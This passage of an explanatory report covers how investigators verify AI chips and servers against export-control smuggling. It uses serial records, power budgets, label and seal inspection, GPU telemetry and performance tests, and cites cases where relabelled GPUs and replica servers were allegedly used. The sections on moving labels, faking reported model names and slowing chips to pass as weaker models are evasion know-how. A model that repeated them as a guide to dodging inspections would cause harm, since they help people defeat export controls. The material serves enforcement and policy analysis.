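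Tax invoices can be slightly more informative here. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes Chinese invoices for 276 Supermicro and 32 Dell servers that a company called Sharetronic sold to its own subsidiary. The invoices listed the server models but not the chips. Every chip available in those models was under US export controls at the time, so the model was enough to show that the servers were restricted, but not where Sharetronic had bought them.

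### Matching a number with the records

An investigator should first put the serial number into a standard form, because people and machines often copy serial numbers incorrectly. The investigator can remove spaces and hyphens and convert lower-case letters to upper case. A letter O may be a zero, and a letter I may be a one. Spreadsheets remove leading zeros and round off the ends of very long numbers, and a barcode scanner may add the prefix S, a standard code for "serial number". It helps to keep the original text or a photograph in case these changes introduce an error.

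Investigators also have to know what object the number identifies. If they look up a rack's number in a list of modules, they won't find it and will wrongly conclude that it was made up.

The investigator then looks the number up, ideally in a reference list and otherwise in the manufacturer's records. If it isn't there, the investigator can try likely misreadings. But many manufacturers number their products in sequence, so changing one character of a false number will often produce a real one that belongs to an unrelated machine. A corrected number should count as a guess until the other details agree with it.

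If the lookup succeeds, the investigator compares four details, beginning with the model. In the Shanghai case, the loan filing and the warranty database both listed a GB300 NVL72, which is good evidence that the number belonged with the description. If the database had returned an ordinary office server, the likely explanations would have been a copying error or a number taken from another machine.

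Dates can show that a recorded history is impossible, as when a server arrives at a port before its manufacturer has shipped it. They also affect whether a shipment was legal. In April 2024 Reuters found that Chinese organisations had obtained restricted NVIDIA chips in servers from Gigabyte, Dell and Supermicro through local resellers, but it couldn't establish whether the resellers had bought them before the United States tightened its rules in November 2023. Investigators might have been able to tell from the manufacturers' shipping dates. The same question will arise in Southeast Asia, because since 19 November 2026 the United States has required a licence for advanced chips sent to or moved within Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

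After checking the date, the investigator compares the chip's current holder with the consignee, the person or company to whom the seller sent the goods. Names are hard to compare because one Chinese company may appear under several English spellings, and a group may buy through one subsidiary and import through another. Company registration numbers are more reliable where the records include them. If the current holder isn't the consignee, a sale or lease should explain the difference, and the investigator can ask to see the documents for it.

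Location is the last detail to compare because a sales record can list several. In November 2025, NVIDIA switched from reporting revenue by customers' billing addresses to reporting it by the location of their headquarters. The change moved no chips, but IBTimes UK reports that it attributed another $7.9 billion of 2024 billings to customers based in China. NVIDIA cautions that a customer's headquarters, the end user and the shipping destination may all be in different places. An investigator should therefore compare the delivery address in one record with the delivery address in another, and treat the other locations as leads.

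One person rarely has all of this information. Malaysia's trade minister responded to the Shanghai case by urging NVIDIA to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share the checks it had made on them, so that the authorities could monitor where the chips ended up. His government presumably had the import declarations already, but it lacked the sales records needed to identify which of those imports to look at.

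### Comparing total quantities

A shipment can pass all of these comparisons even if most of it later goes elsewhere, because the serial numbers are real, the models and dates are correct, and the consignee did receive the goods at the stated address. The total quantity may still reveal the diversion.

In an invented example, a cloud company imports 2,000 servers, with eight GPUs each, for a data centre near Porto. The manufacturer confirms all 2,000 serial numbers. The local electricity company says the site's connection can supply 12 megawatts.

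1. Assume that each server draws 10 kilowatts at full load, and that cooling and other equipment add 25%. Each server then needs 12.5 kilowatts.
2. The connection supplies 12,000 kilowatts. Dividing by 12.5 gives room for 960 servers.
3. The company imported 2,000, so 1,040 servers, containing 8,320 GPUs, are more than the site can run.

The investigator should check how wrong the assumptions would have to be to explain the surplus. If the servers drew 8 kilowatts each, the site could run 1,200, still leaving a surplus of 800. To run all 2,000, the servers would have to average 4.8 kilowatts each, less than half the assumed full load. An operator could limit them to that level, but this would be unusual for such expensive hardware.

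The company could more plausibly say that it has a second site, is waiting for a larger grid connection, or has sold some of the servers lawfully, and it could document any of these if true. It may also say that the surplus is in storage, which an inspector can check by visiting the warehouse. At the price declared for Kezhan's "storage chassis", 1,040 servers would be worth about $275 million, and few companies would leave that much equipment in boxes for long.

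Analysts need to check the units, because one item on a customs form could be a rack with 72 GPUs, a server with eight or a board with one. Servers that a company moves between its own subsidiaries may also appear twice in the import totals. Above all, the two totals have to describe the same kind of thing. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025) reports that Bloomberg found Chinese plans for data centres with about 115,000 restricted NVIDIA chips, mostly in Xinjiang, while US officials believed that only about 25,000 such chips had reached China. The first figure counts chips that companies hoped to buy, so it couldn't show that the second was wrong. Epoch AI's later estimate of smuggling is far above 25,000 even at its low end, which is much better evidence that the official figure was too low.

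A power comparison can also only cast doubt on a company's account, not confirm it. If the data centre near Porto had a 40-megawatt connection, all 2,000 servers would fit, but the company could still have sent half of them abroad. Smugglers who expect this check will choose a large site or exaggerate the size of a small one. Local media have described the Yangtze River Delta Project as designed for up to 800,000 servers, enough to cover almost any import total. The investigator should therefore use the capacity the electricity company had connected on the date of the comparison, not the capacity the operator plans.

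The calculation doesn't show which 1,040 servers are missing. To find out, an investigator has to visit the site, read the serial numbers of the servers installed there and cross those numbers off the list of 2,000. The investigator can then give the remaining numbers to warranty departments and lenders, in case anyone asks for a repair to one of these servers or a loan against it.

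## Inspecting labels, packages and boards

Checking serial numbers against a list works only if each label is still on the machine it left the factory on. In two American prosecutions, investigators allege that smugglers mislabelled hardware with ordinary stickers. One group is said to have put a false brand on real GPUs, and the other to have put serial numbers on fake servers.

### GPUs labelled as adapters

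Operation Gatekeeper is the US government's investigation of a network that sent NVIDIA GPUs to China. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The US attorney called the case the first AI diversion conviction, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

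Hsu's early shipments relied on false paperwork. The Wire China reports that in October 2024 he bought 60 H100 baseboards from the computer maker Lenovo for $10.8 million and told Lenovo they were for an American user. Each baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight GPUs. He declared the shipment as "Computer Servers", according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, and it reached Hong Kong through Singapore. In February 2025 Commerce Department agents stopped his next shipment, of 32 baseboards, in Atlanta. He then turned to a group of warehouses around New York.

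The relabelling in those warehouses is still an allegation, made in a sworn statement by Fox (2025), a Commerce Department special agent, in *Criminal Complaint*. Fox says workers replaced NVIDIA's labels on GPUs with labels bearing the name SANDKYAN, which investigators believe is a fake company. The export paperwork described the goods as "adapters", "adapter modules" or "contactor controllers". Agents, one of them undercover, watched the relabelling at a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and the government then detained the GPUs. Prosecutors say that Fanyue Gong, who owned a small technology company in New York, directed the workers.

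A customs officer who glanced at one of these boards would have seen a label that matched the paperwork. Looking up the serial number wouldn't have helped either, because there was no longer an NVIDIA number to look up. The Wire China reports that the workers covered the old labels rather than removing them. If that is true of some boards, an inspector could have found the original serial number by peeling off the new label.

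People who knew what to look for could recognise the relabelled GPUs. Fox says the network thought the undercover agent had stolen the GPUs, and that it offered $1 million to get them back if its own people could inspect them first. Benlin Yuan, who ran a Virginia IT company, allegedly helped to organise six inspectors. According to The Wire China, they opened the SANDKYAN boxes, compared the contents with photographs of boards with NVIDIA labels, and were satisfied. An associate then wired the money to a government-controlled account. These inspectors had an easier task than a customs officer because they expected to find GPUs, but a customs officer with the right photographs could use the same method.

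Fox says that when an accomplice wanted the false labels on another batch of GPUs, Yuan told his employee to leave them off because they might look suspicious. The employee removed NVIDIA's labels and did not replace them. A GPU without a label is also suspicious, because NVIDIA's modules leave the factory with a serial-number tag.

Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, and in March 2026 The Wire China reported that they were awaiting a jury trial in Houston. The court had scheduled Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026.

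### Replicas with serial numbers

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people associated with the server manufacturer Supermicro with conspiring to divert its servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Supermicro is not a defendant, as it noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

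The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming that it would use them itself, and that a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To satisfy Supermicro's compliance staff, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer was supposed to be storing the real servers. The department published photographs of replicas from an audit that the manufacturer carried out in August 2025.

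Some of the same replicas allegedly reappeared at a Commerce Department inspection in December. Beforehand, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them doing it.

The department does not say where the stickers came from. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026) reports that they came from genuine servers. If so, the servers in China have lost their outside labels, and an investigator who found one would have to open or query it to learn its number. If the stickers were copies, the originals may still be on the servers in China, and each number would be duplicated.

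Either way, looking up a genuine number would have exposed nothing, as with the empty shells in Oslo. The manufacturer would have confirmed that it had sold that server to the company renting the warehouse.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea doesn't establish every detail of the indictment or the guilt of the other two defendants. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Sun's sentencing is due in September 2027 and describes the buyer as based in Thailand. Liaw pleaded not guilty, with a trial date of 2 November 2026, and Chang was still a fugitive.

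Nobody is known to have uncovered either scheme by reading a label. In the New Jersey case, agents had received information about the pallets two days before they visited. These cases are weak evidence against label checks, because the news rarely reports when an officer turns away a badly labelled pallet at a port. They do suggest that inspectors need a better method when the people they are inspecting have prepared for an inspection.

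### From the label to the die

An inspector can start with checks that take minutes, and do more thorough ones only if something looks wrong or the item is randomly selected. The times below are rough and assume one eight-GPU server, already unboxed.

| Check | False identification it can reveal | Time and damage |
|---|---|---|
| Compare label, packaging and case | Careless relabelling or label transfer | 5 minutes, no damage |
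| Weigh | Light replicas; servers declared as small parts | 5 minutes with a suitable scale, no damage |
| Open the case | Replicas; missing GPUs; controlled GPUs under another name | 15 minutes, broken seals |
| Read board and package markings | Relabelled modules; modules from another server | 15 minutes for visible tags, hours if heat sinks come off |
| X-ray the package or examine the die | Dummy packages; remarked chips | Laboratory visit; exposing the die can destroy the chip |
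| Power on | Replicas and dead modules | 30 minutes or more, with a suitable power supply |

To check the outside of a server, the inspector needs photographs of a genuine one of the same model and production period. The typeface, label position and air vent layout should all match, and the barcode should scan to the same number as the printed text. Old glue around a label may mean that somebody replaced it, but it may also be left over from a customer's asset tag. Smugglers who closely copy the manufacturer's case and use its labels and boxes, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case, may pass this check.

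Weighing is the cheapest way to check what is inside. NVIDIA's own eight-GPU H100 server weighs about 130 kg, most of which is heat sinks, power supplies, fans and circuit boards. An empty replica would be far lighter unless somebody had added ballast. Prosecutors haven't published the weight of the Supermicro replicas, so it's unclear whether weighing would have exposed them. Weight could also have raised questions about the SANDKYAN boards. Fox says that orders to the warehouse company typically gave only the number of pallets, their weight and their dimensions, which would be enough for a customs officer to ask why an "adapter" was so heavy.

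Weighing can't distinguish two GPU models with similar heat sinks, so the inspector eventually has to open some cases. The baseboard of an eight-GPU server, with its large heat sinks, is easy to recognise, and anyone building a replica would need to copy it convincingly. Opening the case also shows whether someone has removed the GPUs, which weighing might miss if they put something heavy in the GPUs' place.

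With the case open, the inspector can compare the module serial numbers with the server manufacturer's record of which modules it installed. This is a much better test than checking the label on the case, because someone who moved a label from another server would also have to reproduce eight module numbers. One or two mismatches may only reflect repairs, which the repair log should show. If none of the eight numbers match, the server's label probably belongs to another machine.

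The markings on the GPU package usually sit under the heat sink. To read them, a technician has to remove the heat sink, clean off the heat-conducting material beneath it, and apply new material afterwards. A mistake can crack the silicon or leave the GPU running too hot. An owner would reasonably want the manufacturer's technicians to do this, and the parties would have to agree beforehand who pays for damage.

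X-rays can show the arrangement of dies and memory inside a package, so they can reveal an empty dummy. They can't read the die identifier, which the chip stores electrically. Customs authorities already X-ray whole shipping containers. Such a scan should distinguish empty cases from loaded servers without anyone unpacking them, but it is unlikely to distinguish one GPU model from another.

An inspector who can see the die clearly may still be unable to tell which product it is, because the H100, H200 and H800 all use the same NVIDIA die design. They differ in their memory or in which functions NVIDIA has limited. The inspector could establish that a supposed gaming card is a Hopper data-centre GPU, but might need to run it to find out which one.

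Powering on a server is the most direct test for the Supermicro replicas, which prosecutors said did not work. It comes last because a warehouse may not have the roughly 10 kilowatts of power that an eight-GPU server draws, and a liquid-cooled server also needs a cooling loop. A genuine server can fail to start after months in a box, so the inspector should open the case after one failure. A successful start shows that the case contains a working computer, though its software may still report a false model or number.

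In practice, inspectors open only a sample of servers because opening every case would take too long. At $250,000 per server, a buyer could get 10,000 servers for $2.5 billion. Opening them all at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

Who carries out the inspection matters as much as the tools. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises the indictment, which alleges that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, helped the buyer to control access during audits, and helped to produce false leases so that the buyer would appear to have enough data-centre space. An inspector whom the buyer couldn't choose, who arrived at short notice and chose on the spot which servers to open, would have been much harder to deceive. Short notice would have left less time to set up thousands of replicas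 and move labels.

### Tests for remarked components

The electronics industry has dealt with false markings for decades, mostly on much smaller parts. A counterfeiter removes the original marking from an old or cheap component and prints that of a more valuable one. The SANDKYAN labels did the reverse, making expensive GPUs look cheap. Component counterfeiting is closer to the replica problem, in which somebody passes off a worthless object as a valuable one.

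The main collection of test methods is AS6171, a standard that the engineering body SAE International first published in 2016. It has separate parts for different techniques, and a laboratory chooses among them according to the risk. Examiners can:

- look at the surface under a microscope for sanding marks, a second coating or misplaced text;
- apply solvents to see whether the marking or coating comes off;
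- use X-ray fluorescence, which identifies metals, to check whether the contacts have the right composition;
- take an X-ray image and compare the inside with a known genuine part;
- use acoustic microscopy, which builds an image from sound waves, to find hidden layers and gaps;
- open the package and read the maker's marks on the die;
- run electrical tests to see whether the part performs as specified.

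These tests have caught remarked parts. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 16 electronic parts it had bought through internet trading platforms. It had ordered 12 of them under real part numbers, choosing parts that were rare or asking for manufacturing dates after production had ended. A laboratory tested these 12 using methods that included electron microscopy and X-ray analysis, and classed them all as suspected counterfeits. The office had made up the part numbers for the other four, and sellers supplied parts with those numbers.

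The result shows that the tests can detect remarking, but not how often they miss it. The office deliberately placed orders that honest sellers would have struggled to fill, and it had no independent way of knowing which of the 12 parts with real part numbers were genuine. To measure the error rate, a laboratory would have to test a mixed batch of real and altered parts without knowing which were which. The manufacturer could fairly easily supply both kinds of AI module.

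Visual inspection transfers best to AI hardware because a large module has many features to compare: connectors, screw positions, component layouts and printed part numbers. X-ray imaging also transfers, but thick metal heat sinks can obscure the image, so a laboratory would probably want to remove them. Solvent tests are useful for printed labels and painted markings but less informative about laser-engraved marks. X-ray fluorescence is harder to interpret on a finished module because solder, contacts and neighbouring components contribute to the reading. Acoustic microscopy normally needs a liquid between the instrument and the part, which makes it awkward for an assembled board that has to go back into service.

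Opening the package destroys the chip, so it is the test least suited to routine use. Hsu's first purchase works out at $180,000 per baseboard, or $22,500 per GPU if each board held eight. At that price, destroying 50 GPUs would cost more than $1 million. An inspector could justify opening a few seized chips, or modules that have already failed, but not a customer's working hardware. AI chips are easier to test electrically, because the inspector can often use the server the GPU is already in instead of building a special test rig.

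All these methods work better with a genuine sample for comparison. Manufacturers have plenty of samples and can help their own governments. Inspectors under an international agreement might need the parties to deposit reference modules with a body they all accept, along with photographs and X-ray images for each product revision. Otherwise, an ordinary change of supplier could look like tampering.

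### Labels and seals that show tampering

Some tamper-evident labels have a brittle layer that breaks when someone lifts them, and others leave a pattern behind. If the Supermicro stickers did come from real servers, the original labels evidently came off well enough to reuse. Brittle labels would have forced the brokers to print copies, so they are a real improvement only if they are also hard to copy, for example because they have a hologram or a random pattern that the manufacturer has photographed.

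A seal is meant to show whether somebody has opened a container or case, but it doesn't stop them from doing so. It may be a numbered bolt on a shipping container or a strip of adhesive film across the lid of a server. It's useful only if somebody records its number and appearance when attaching it and somebody else compares them later, because an inspector who only checks that a seal is present will accept a replacement.

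A team led by Roger Johnston at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and later at Argonne, tested more than 200 kinds of seal, from cheap plastic ones to expensive electronic ones. The team reported that one practised person with ordinary tools could defeat all of them, usually within minutes, and that a seal's price was a poor guide to its security. Johnston also argued that inspectors could catch many of these attacks if they learned what each attack looks like and spent more time on each seal.

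These results show what skilled testers could do to seals. Nobody knows how often smugglers do the same, because a successful attack leaves the inspector thinking that nothing has happened. The results are still a good reason not to let checking for an intact seal completely replace opening the case. The International Atomic Energy Agency's traditional metal seals are a better model than commercial warranty stickers. The agency records marks inside each seal before use, then checks the marks against that record when inspectors bring the seal back.

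Legitimate repairs would break many seals in a data centre. CNAS used a rough annual failure rate of 5% for GPUs. At that rate, if failures are independent, the chance that all eight GPUs in a server last a year is about 66% (0.95⁸), so technicians would open roughly a third of the servers each year for GPU failures alone. Each opening would need a record of the old seal, the new seal and the work done, which an inspector could compare with the manufacturer's replacement modules. A seal on each module might need replacing less often than one on the case, but the inspector would have to open the case to see it.

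### Marks in the package and the silicon

A mark engraved in the hardware is harder to move than a glued-on label. A manufacturer could engrave the module serial number into the board or the metal frame around the GPU, and a matching code on the package. To transfer the number, someone would have to move the engraved part or make a convincing copy of it. Engraving costs little, withstands heat, and lets a repair technician read the number when the paper label is missing. Smugglers could still grind it off, but the damage would show that a mark had been removed.

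The die identifier already takes this principle further, since its fuses are inside the silicon. Multibeam, a Californian company that makes electron-beam lithography machines, has proposed writing a unique identifier into each chip during fabrication instead of afterwards. Chip factories normally project light through a patterned mask, so every die of a design gets the same circuit. An electron beam needs no mask, so it can draw a different pattern on each die. The identifier would be part of the chip's wiring, and nobody could change it later by blowing more fuses.

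This method adds a manufacturing step that uses an electron-beam machine, which foundries don't ordinarily use for high-volume production. Electron beams are slow because they draw a pattern piece by piece, so Multibeam's machines use several beam columns at once. An identifier is a small pattern, so the added time might be acceptable, but the foundry would still have to fit the step into a process it has tuned for yield. Because the identifier is written during manufacturing, the method would not help identify chips already in use.

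For AI chips, a permanent number in the wiring seems to solve the less urgent problem. The alleged smugglers in both prosecutions changed stickers, and neither case involved altered silicon. The warehouse inspector could not have seen a number in the wiring any more than one in fuses, and a replica with no chip inside would have had neither. Spending the same effort on engraved modules, reliable records of which module belongs in which server, and inspectors who open cases would probably catch more. A number in the wiring would become more valuable if inspectors began reading die identifiers routinely and smugglers responded by trying to corrupt the fuses.

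## Reading the numbers that a running chip reports

Anyone with an account on a running server can list its GPUs in seconds without opening the case. The check is quick enough to cover thousands of chips, and in October 2026 a security firm reported that similar readings, collected over the internet, had revealed restricted NVIDIA GPUs at Chinese addresses. But the numbers pass through software that the owner controls, so they don't prove on their own what the hardware is.

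### Where the numbers come from

| Value | What it identifies | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | The product | A device code that the GPU presents at start-up, which the driver turns into a name |
| Unique ID (UUID) | The GPU | The GPU, through its driver |
| Serial number | The module | Usually a writable memory chip on the board |
| Board part number | The board's design, shared by every board of that version | Usually the same memory chip |
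| Firmware version | The software built into the module | Flash memory on the board, which updates overwrite |

NVIDIA boards store their part number in the inforom, a small data store on the board, according to the documentation for NVML, the programming library behind nvidia-smi. AMD's Linux driver reads the serial number and product number from a similar memory chip. The driver reads a separate unique ID from the GPU itself, and this ID stays the same if the card moves to another computer.

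Recording both the serial number and the unique ID is useful because a GPU can be moved to a different board. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) describes repair shops in China that salvage chips from dead boards. If a shop solders a salvaged GPU onto another board, the serial number should stay with the board and the unique ID should move with the GPU. An inspector who had recorded only serial numbers would miss the change.

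There are three ways to read the values. Programs such as nvidia-smi and AMD's amd-smi read them from the driver on the server. The server's management controller, a small separate computer on the mainboard, can query many modules over its own wiring, even when the main operating system isn't running. Monitoring software collects readings from the driver and sends them to other machines. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, for example, publishes each GPU's exact model and UUID along with its temperature, power use, memory use and errors, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026).

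### Why a reported number isn't proof

The owner can interfere at any stage between the GPU and the reader. The monitoring tool's output is plain text, which any web server could produce without a GPU. Changing the firmware is harder, because recent NVIDIA GPUs accept only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Older cards had weaker checks, and sellers loaded altered firmware onto them to make them report newer model names. In response, the makers of GPU-Z, a free program that displays graphics-card details, added a warning about fake NVIDIA cards in 2018.

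Outsiders can sometimes interfere too. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports in *CVE-2026-0481* (2026) that AMD's counterpart to the exporter had a flaw that could let a remote attacker change a GPU's configuration.

An on-site inspector can remove some of the owner's chances to falsify the reading by starting the server from the inspector's own drive, with a clean operating system and the manufacturer's driver. Comparing the result with the management controller's reading also helps, since someone who falsified the driver's reading may have forgotten the controller's. Both readings still depend on firmware already in the server. A report signed with the chip's device key avoids much of this problem.

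### The B300s at Chinese addresses

Between March and May 2026, the Israeli security firm Lava ran four scans for DCGM Exporters left open to the internet. It found more than 2,000 servers, none of which required a password, reporting more than 12,000 different GPUs worth about $100 million.

On 22 October Lava published an inventory of GPUs it had found at Chinese IP addresses. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, it contained 4,724 GPUs, of which 374 were Blackwell-generation chips and 32 were B300s, among NVIDIA's most powerful chips. About 86% of the Blackwell GPUs appeared in groups of eight, as they would in a server built for AI. Lava didn't name the network's operator. Liu reported in The Information's *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that the B300s' monitoring systems were linked to China Telecom,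 which is state-owned.

The model names are probably right, because the operators seem to have exposed the data by accident and had little apparent reason to falsely list B300s on a page they didn't expect outsiders to read. An inspector should trust the same reading less if the owner was expecting a visit.

The location is much less certain. Lava inferred it from the servers' internet addresses, and cautioned that a proxy or tunnel could route traffic through China while the hardware was elsewhere. The readings could look the same if a Chinese company rented GPUs in Malaysia and managed them through such a tunnel. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* places the chips in China Telecom's own server racks, which is a stronger claim than Lava's evidence supports. China Telecom sells internet connections to other firms, so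 even a correct location wouldn't identify the chips' owner. Lava also said its finding didn't establish an export violation.

The total for China is also uncertain. Help Net Security gives 1,967 GPUs there, less than half of The Vanguard USA's figure, although both describe a worldwide sample of just over 12,000. Lava may have added later scans or changed how it assigned addresses to countries, but neither outlet explains the difference. The finding of 32 B300s doesn't depend on which total is right.

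NVIDIA didn't deny the finding. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that diversion amounted to "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases" and called smuggling a "nonfactor". Court cases include only discovered smuggling, so they can't show the total. Even a small percentage could also represent many GPUs. The same statement put the number in approved countries at tens of millions, and half of one percent of 20 million would be 100,000.

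Tracing the 32 UUIDs could probably reveal more than another scan would. If NVIDIA's production records link each UUID to a module serial number, the company could look up which server manufacturer received the modules. That manufacturer's records could then identify its customer, as Gigabyte's did for the Shanghai rack. NVIDIA's statement doesn't mention such a search.

### Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA announced in December 2025, collects similar readings with the owner's consent. A program that the customer installs on its servers sends data to a dashboard that NVIDIA hosts. According to NVIDIA's announcement, the dashboard covers power use, utilisation, memory bandwidth, the health of the links between GPUs, overheating, errors and software settings, and can group machines by location.

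The software can also estimate a GPU's location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* cites a Reuters report that the software times messages between the customer's machines and NVIDIA's servers, and is about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation. Unlike an address lookup, timing puts an upper limit on the distance. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 20 milliseconds of the request must have come from within 2,000 km. An owner can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. Showing that the reply came from the GPU in question would still require a signature.

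Installation is optional, and NVIDIA has avoided saying whether the software could be used against smuggling. When MIT Technology Review asked in October 2026, NVIDIA replied with a statement that diversion was insignificant, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports compulsory location checks, told the magazine that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put anything in writing. NVIDIA didn't respond to a request to confirm his account. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, has called such requirements "potentially infeasible".

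NVIDIA has a commercial reason to be vague. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the confidential computing capabilities* recounts that Chinese authorities summoned the company in 2025 over suspected backdoors in its H20 chips. NVIDIA's chief security officer published a denial titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches." Selling Fleet Intelligence as a way to enforce American export controls would make that denial harder for Chinese authorities to believe.

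Optional software could still help if an export licence required the buyer to run it. The exporter would then have a list of chips, identified by UUID, that should report every day, and could ask about any that stopped. Some of those that stopped would have failed or be waiting for repair, so the check would work best alongside the repair records.

### Testing whether the hardware matches the name

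Giving a GPU another model's name is easier than giving it that model's memory and speed. Sometimes the specification contradicts the name even in purchasing documents. Live in the Future summarises an April 2026 investigation of Chinese university tenders by Sunny Cheung and Kai-shing Lau of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. Several tenders asked for "domestic chips" with 141 GB of memory, which the article says only NVIDIA's H200 offers. The tenders don't show what the universities received, but an inspector can also compare a running chip's name with its specification.

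Memory size alone isn't enough to identify a chip, because some of the repair shops that GamersNexus visited add memory to gaming cards. The inspector should also measure speed, power draw and the links between GPUs, without relying on the chip's own counters. The H100 has counters for calculations, memory traffic, link traffic and power, but Ansari points out that they were designed for debugging and can be accessed through firmware interfaces. It's safer to run a test program that the inspector supplies and time it with the inspector's own clock.

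In a hypothetical example, a company has to show an inspector a server with eight B300s. It has sold the B300s and replaced them with eight B200s, the previous model, altered to report the name B300 and 288 GB of memory.

| Property of one GPU | B300, as claimed | B200, as installed |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 288 GB | 192 GB |
| Speed in 4-bit arithmetic | 14 petaflops | About 9.3 petaflops |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | About 8 TB/s |
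| Processor cores | 148 | 148 |
| Link to other GPUs | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |

The Russian technology site ixbt's *Контрабанда пробила запреты США* (2026) gives the B300's memory size and bandwidth, and The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* gives its speed. Tom's Hardware reports that the B300's memory and 4-bit speed are 50% higher than the B200's, so dividing the B300's figures by 1.5 gives the B200's. Only memory and 4-bit speed clearly distinguish the two models.

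1. The inspector disconnects the server from the network, so that no outside machine can help.
2. The test program fills each GPU with 250 GB of random data that it can't compress or recompute, then reads it all back. At 8 TB/s, a B300 needs about 0.03 seconds. A B200 has room for only 192 GB, so the other 58 GB must go somewhere else. If it goes into the server's main memory, over a connection that carries about 64 GB/s, reading it back takes about 0.9 seconds.
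3. The program does this on all eight GPUs at once. Otherwise, a B200 could borrow memory from its neighbours over the fast links, and would take only about twice as long as a B300.
4. Each GPU then performs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ calculations in 4-bit arithmetic. A B300 would take 100 seconds at its peak speed, or 143 seconds at a more realistic 70% of peak. A B200 would take 150 seconds even at its theoretical peak, so a correct result in less than 150 seconds rules it out.
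5. A meter on the power cables shows whether the work is happening inside the case. Eight GPUs that draw about a kilowatt each should push the reading above 8 kilowatts.

The inspector has to check the answers as well as the time, or the server could return nonsense quickly. If the server multiplies two large tables of numbers (matrices) A and B and returns C, the inspector can pick a random column of numbers r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is wrong, the two will almost certainly differ by more than rounding error. This takes far less work than repeating the multiplication, so a laptop may be enough.

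The inspector also has to compare the test result with the right published speed. NVIDIA often advertises a higher speed that applies only to data with a particular pattern of zeros, and comparing the result of an ordinary test with that figure would make a genuine chip look fake.

Power and link readings are more useful for detecting a cruder substitute. An RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a power limit of 450 watts and no fast links to other cards, and adding memory wouldn't change either.

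The same tests can distinguish the H100, H200 and H800, even though they share a die design. The H200 has 141 GB of memory, while the other two normally have 80 GB. NVIDIA rates the H100's links at 900 GB/s and the H800's at 400 GB/s, so timing a transfer between two GPUs should tell those two models apart.

Core counts wouldn't help with those three, but they can distinguish some other chip models, and they leave traces in finished AI systems. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* describes how the research group Unemployment Labs recovered traces of the random numbers developers had used to start training. The group then searched for the hardware settings that would reproduce them. Six AI models from four Chinese companies matched Blackwell GPUs with 148 or 152 cores, and the method gave the right answer for all 24 AI models whose developers had disclosed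 their hardware. It can't distinguish a B200 from a B300 or show where the GPUs were. It would also be weaker if developers expected it, because they could probably generate the starting numbers some other way.

Speed tests work much less well when the owner wants a chip to look weaker than it is, which is the more useful disguise for getting past export controls. An owner can easily slow a GPU down but can't push it past its limits. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* puts the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that NVIDIA was reportedly planning for China, at half the B300's performance. If the United States allowed B30A sales, a B300 slowed to half speed during an inspection might pass as a B30A. Opening the package would be more reliable, since media reports describe the B30A as having one large die where the B300 has two.

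A more advanced chip is occasionally worse at a particular task. NVIDIA's specifications for its eight-GPU boards list 296 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic for the B200 and 10 for the B300, so a B300 posing as a B200 would fail a test of 64-bit speed.

All these tests can identify a chip's model but can't distinguish one chip from another of the same model. If the company had swapped its eight licensed B300s for eight others, every measurement would still match. To detect the swap, the inspector would need a device key or the tiny timing differences between chips of the same model.

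## Asking a chip to prove its identity with a secret key

A copied serial number or UUID works as well as the original. A signature is harder to fake because the chip uses its secret key to sign a new challenge each time, so recording earlier signatures doesn't let someone produce the next one. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can already do this. A valid signature is strong evidence of which chip responded, but that evidence is much weaker if a copy of the key exists outside the chip. The signature also doesn't show where the chip is.

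### The exchange

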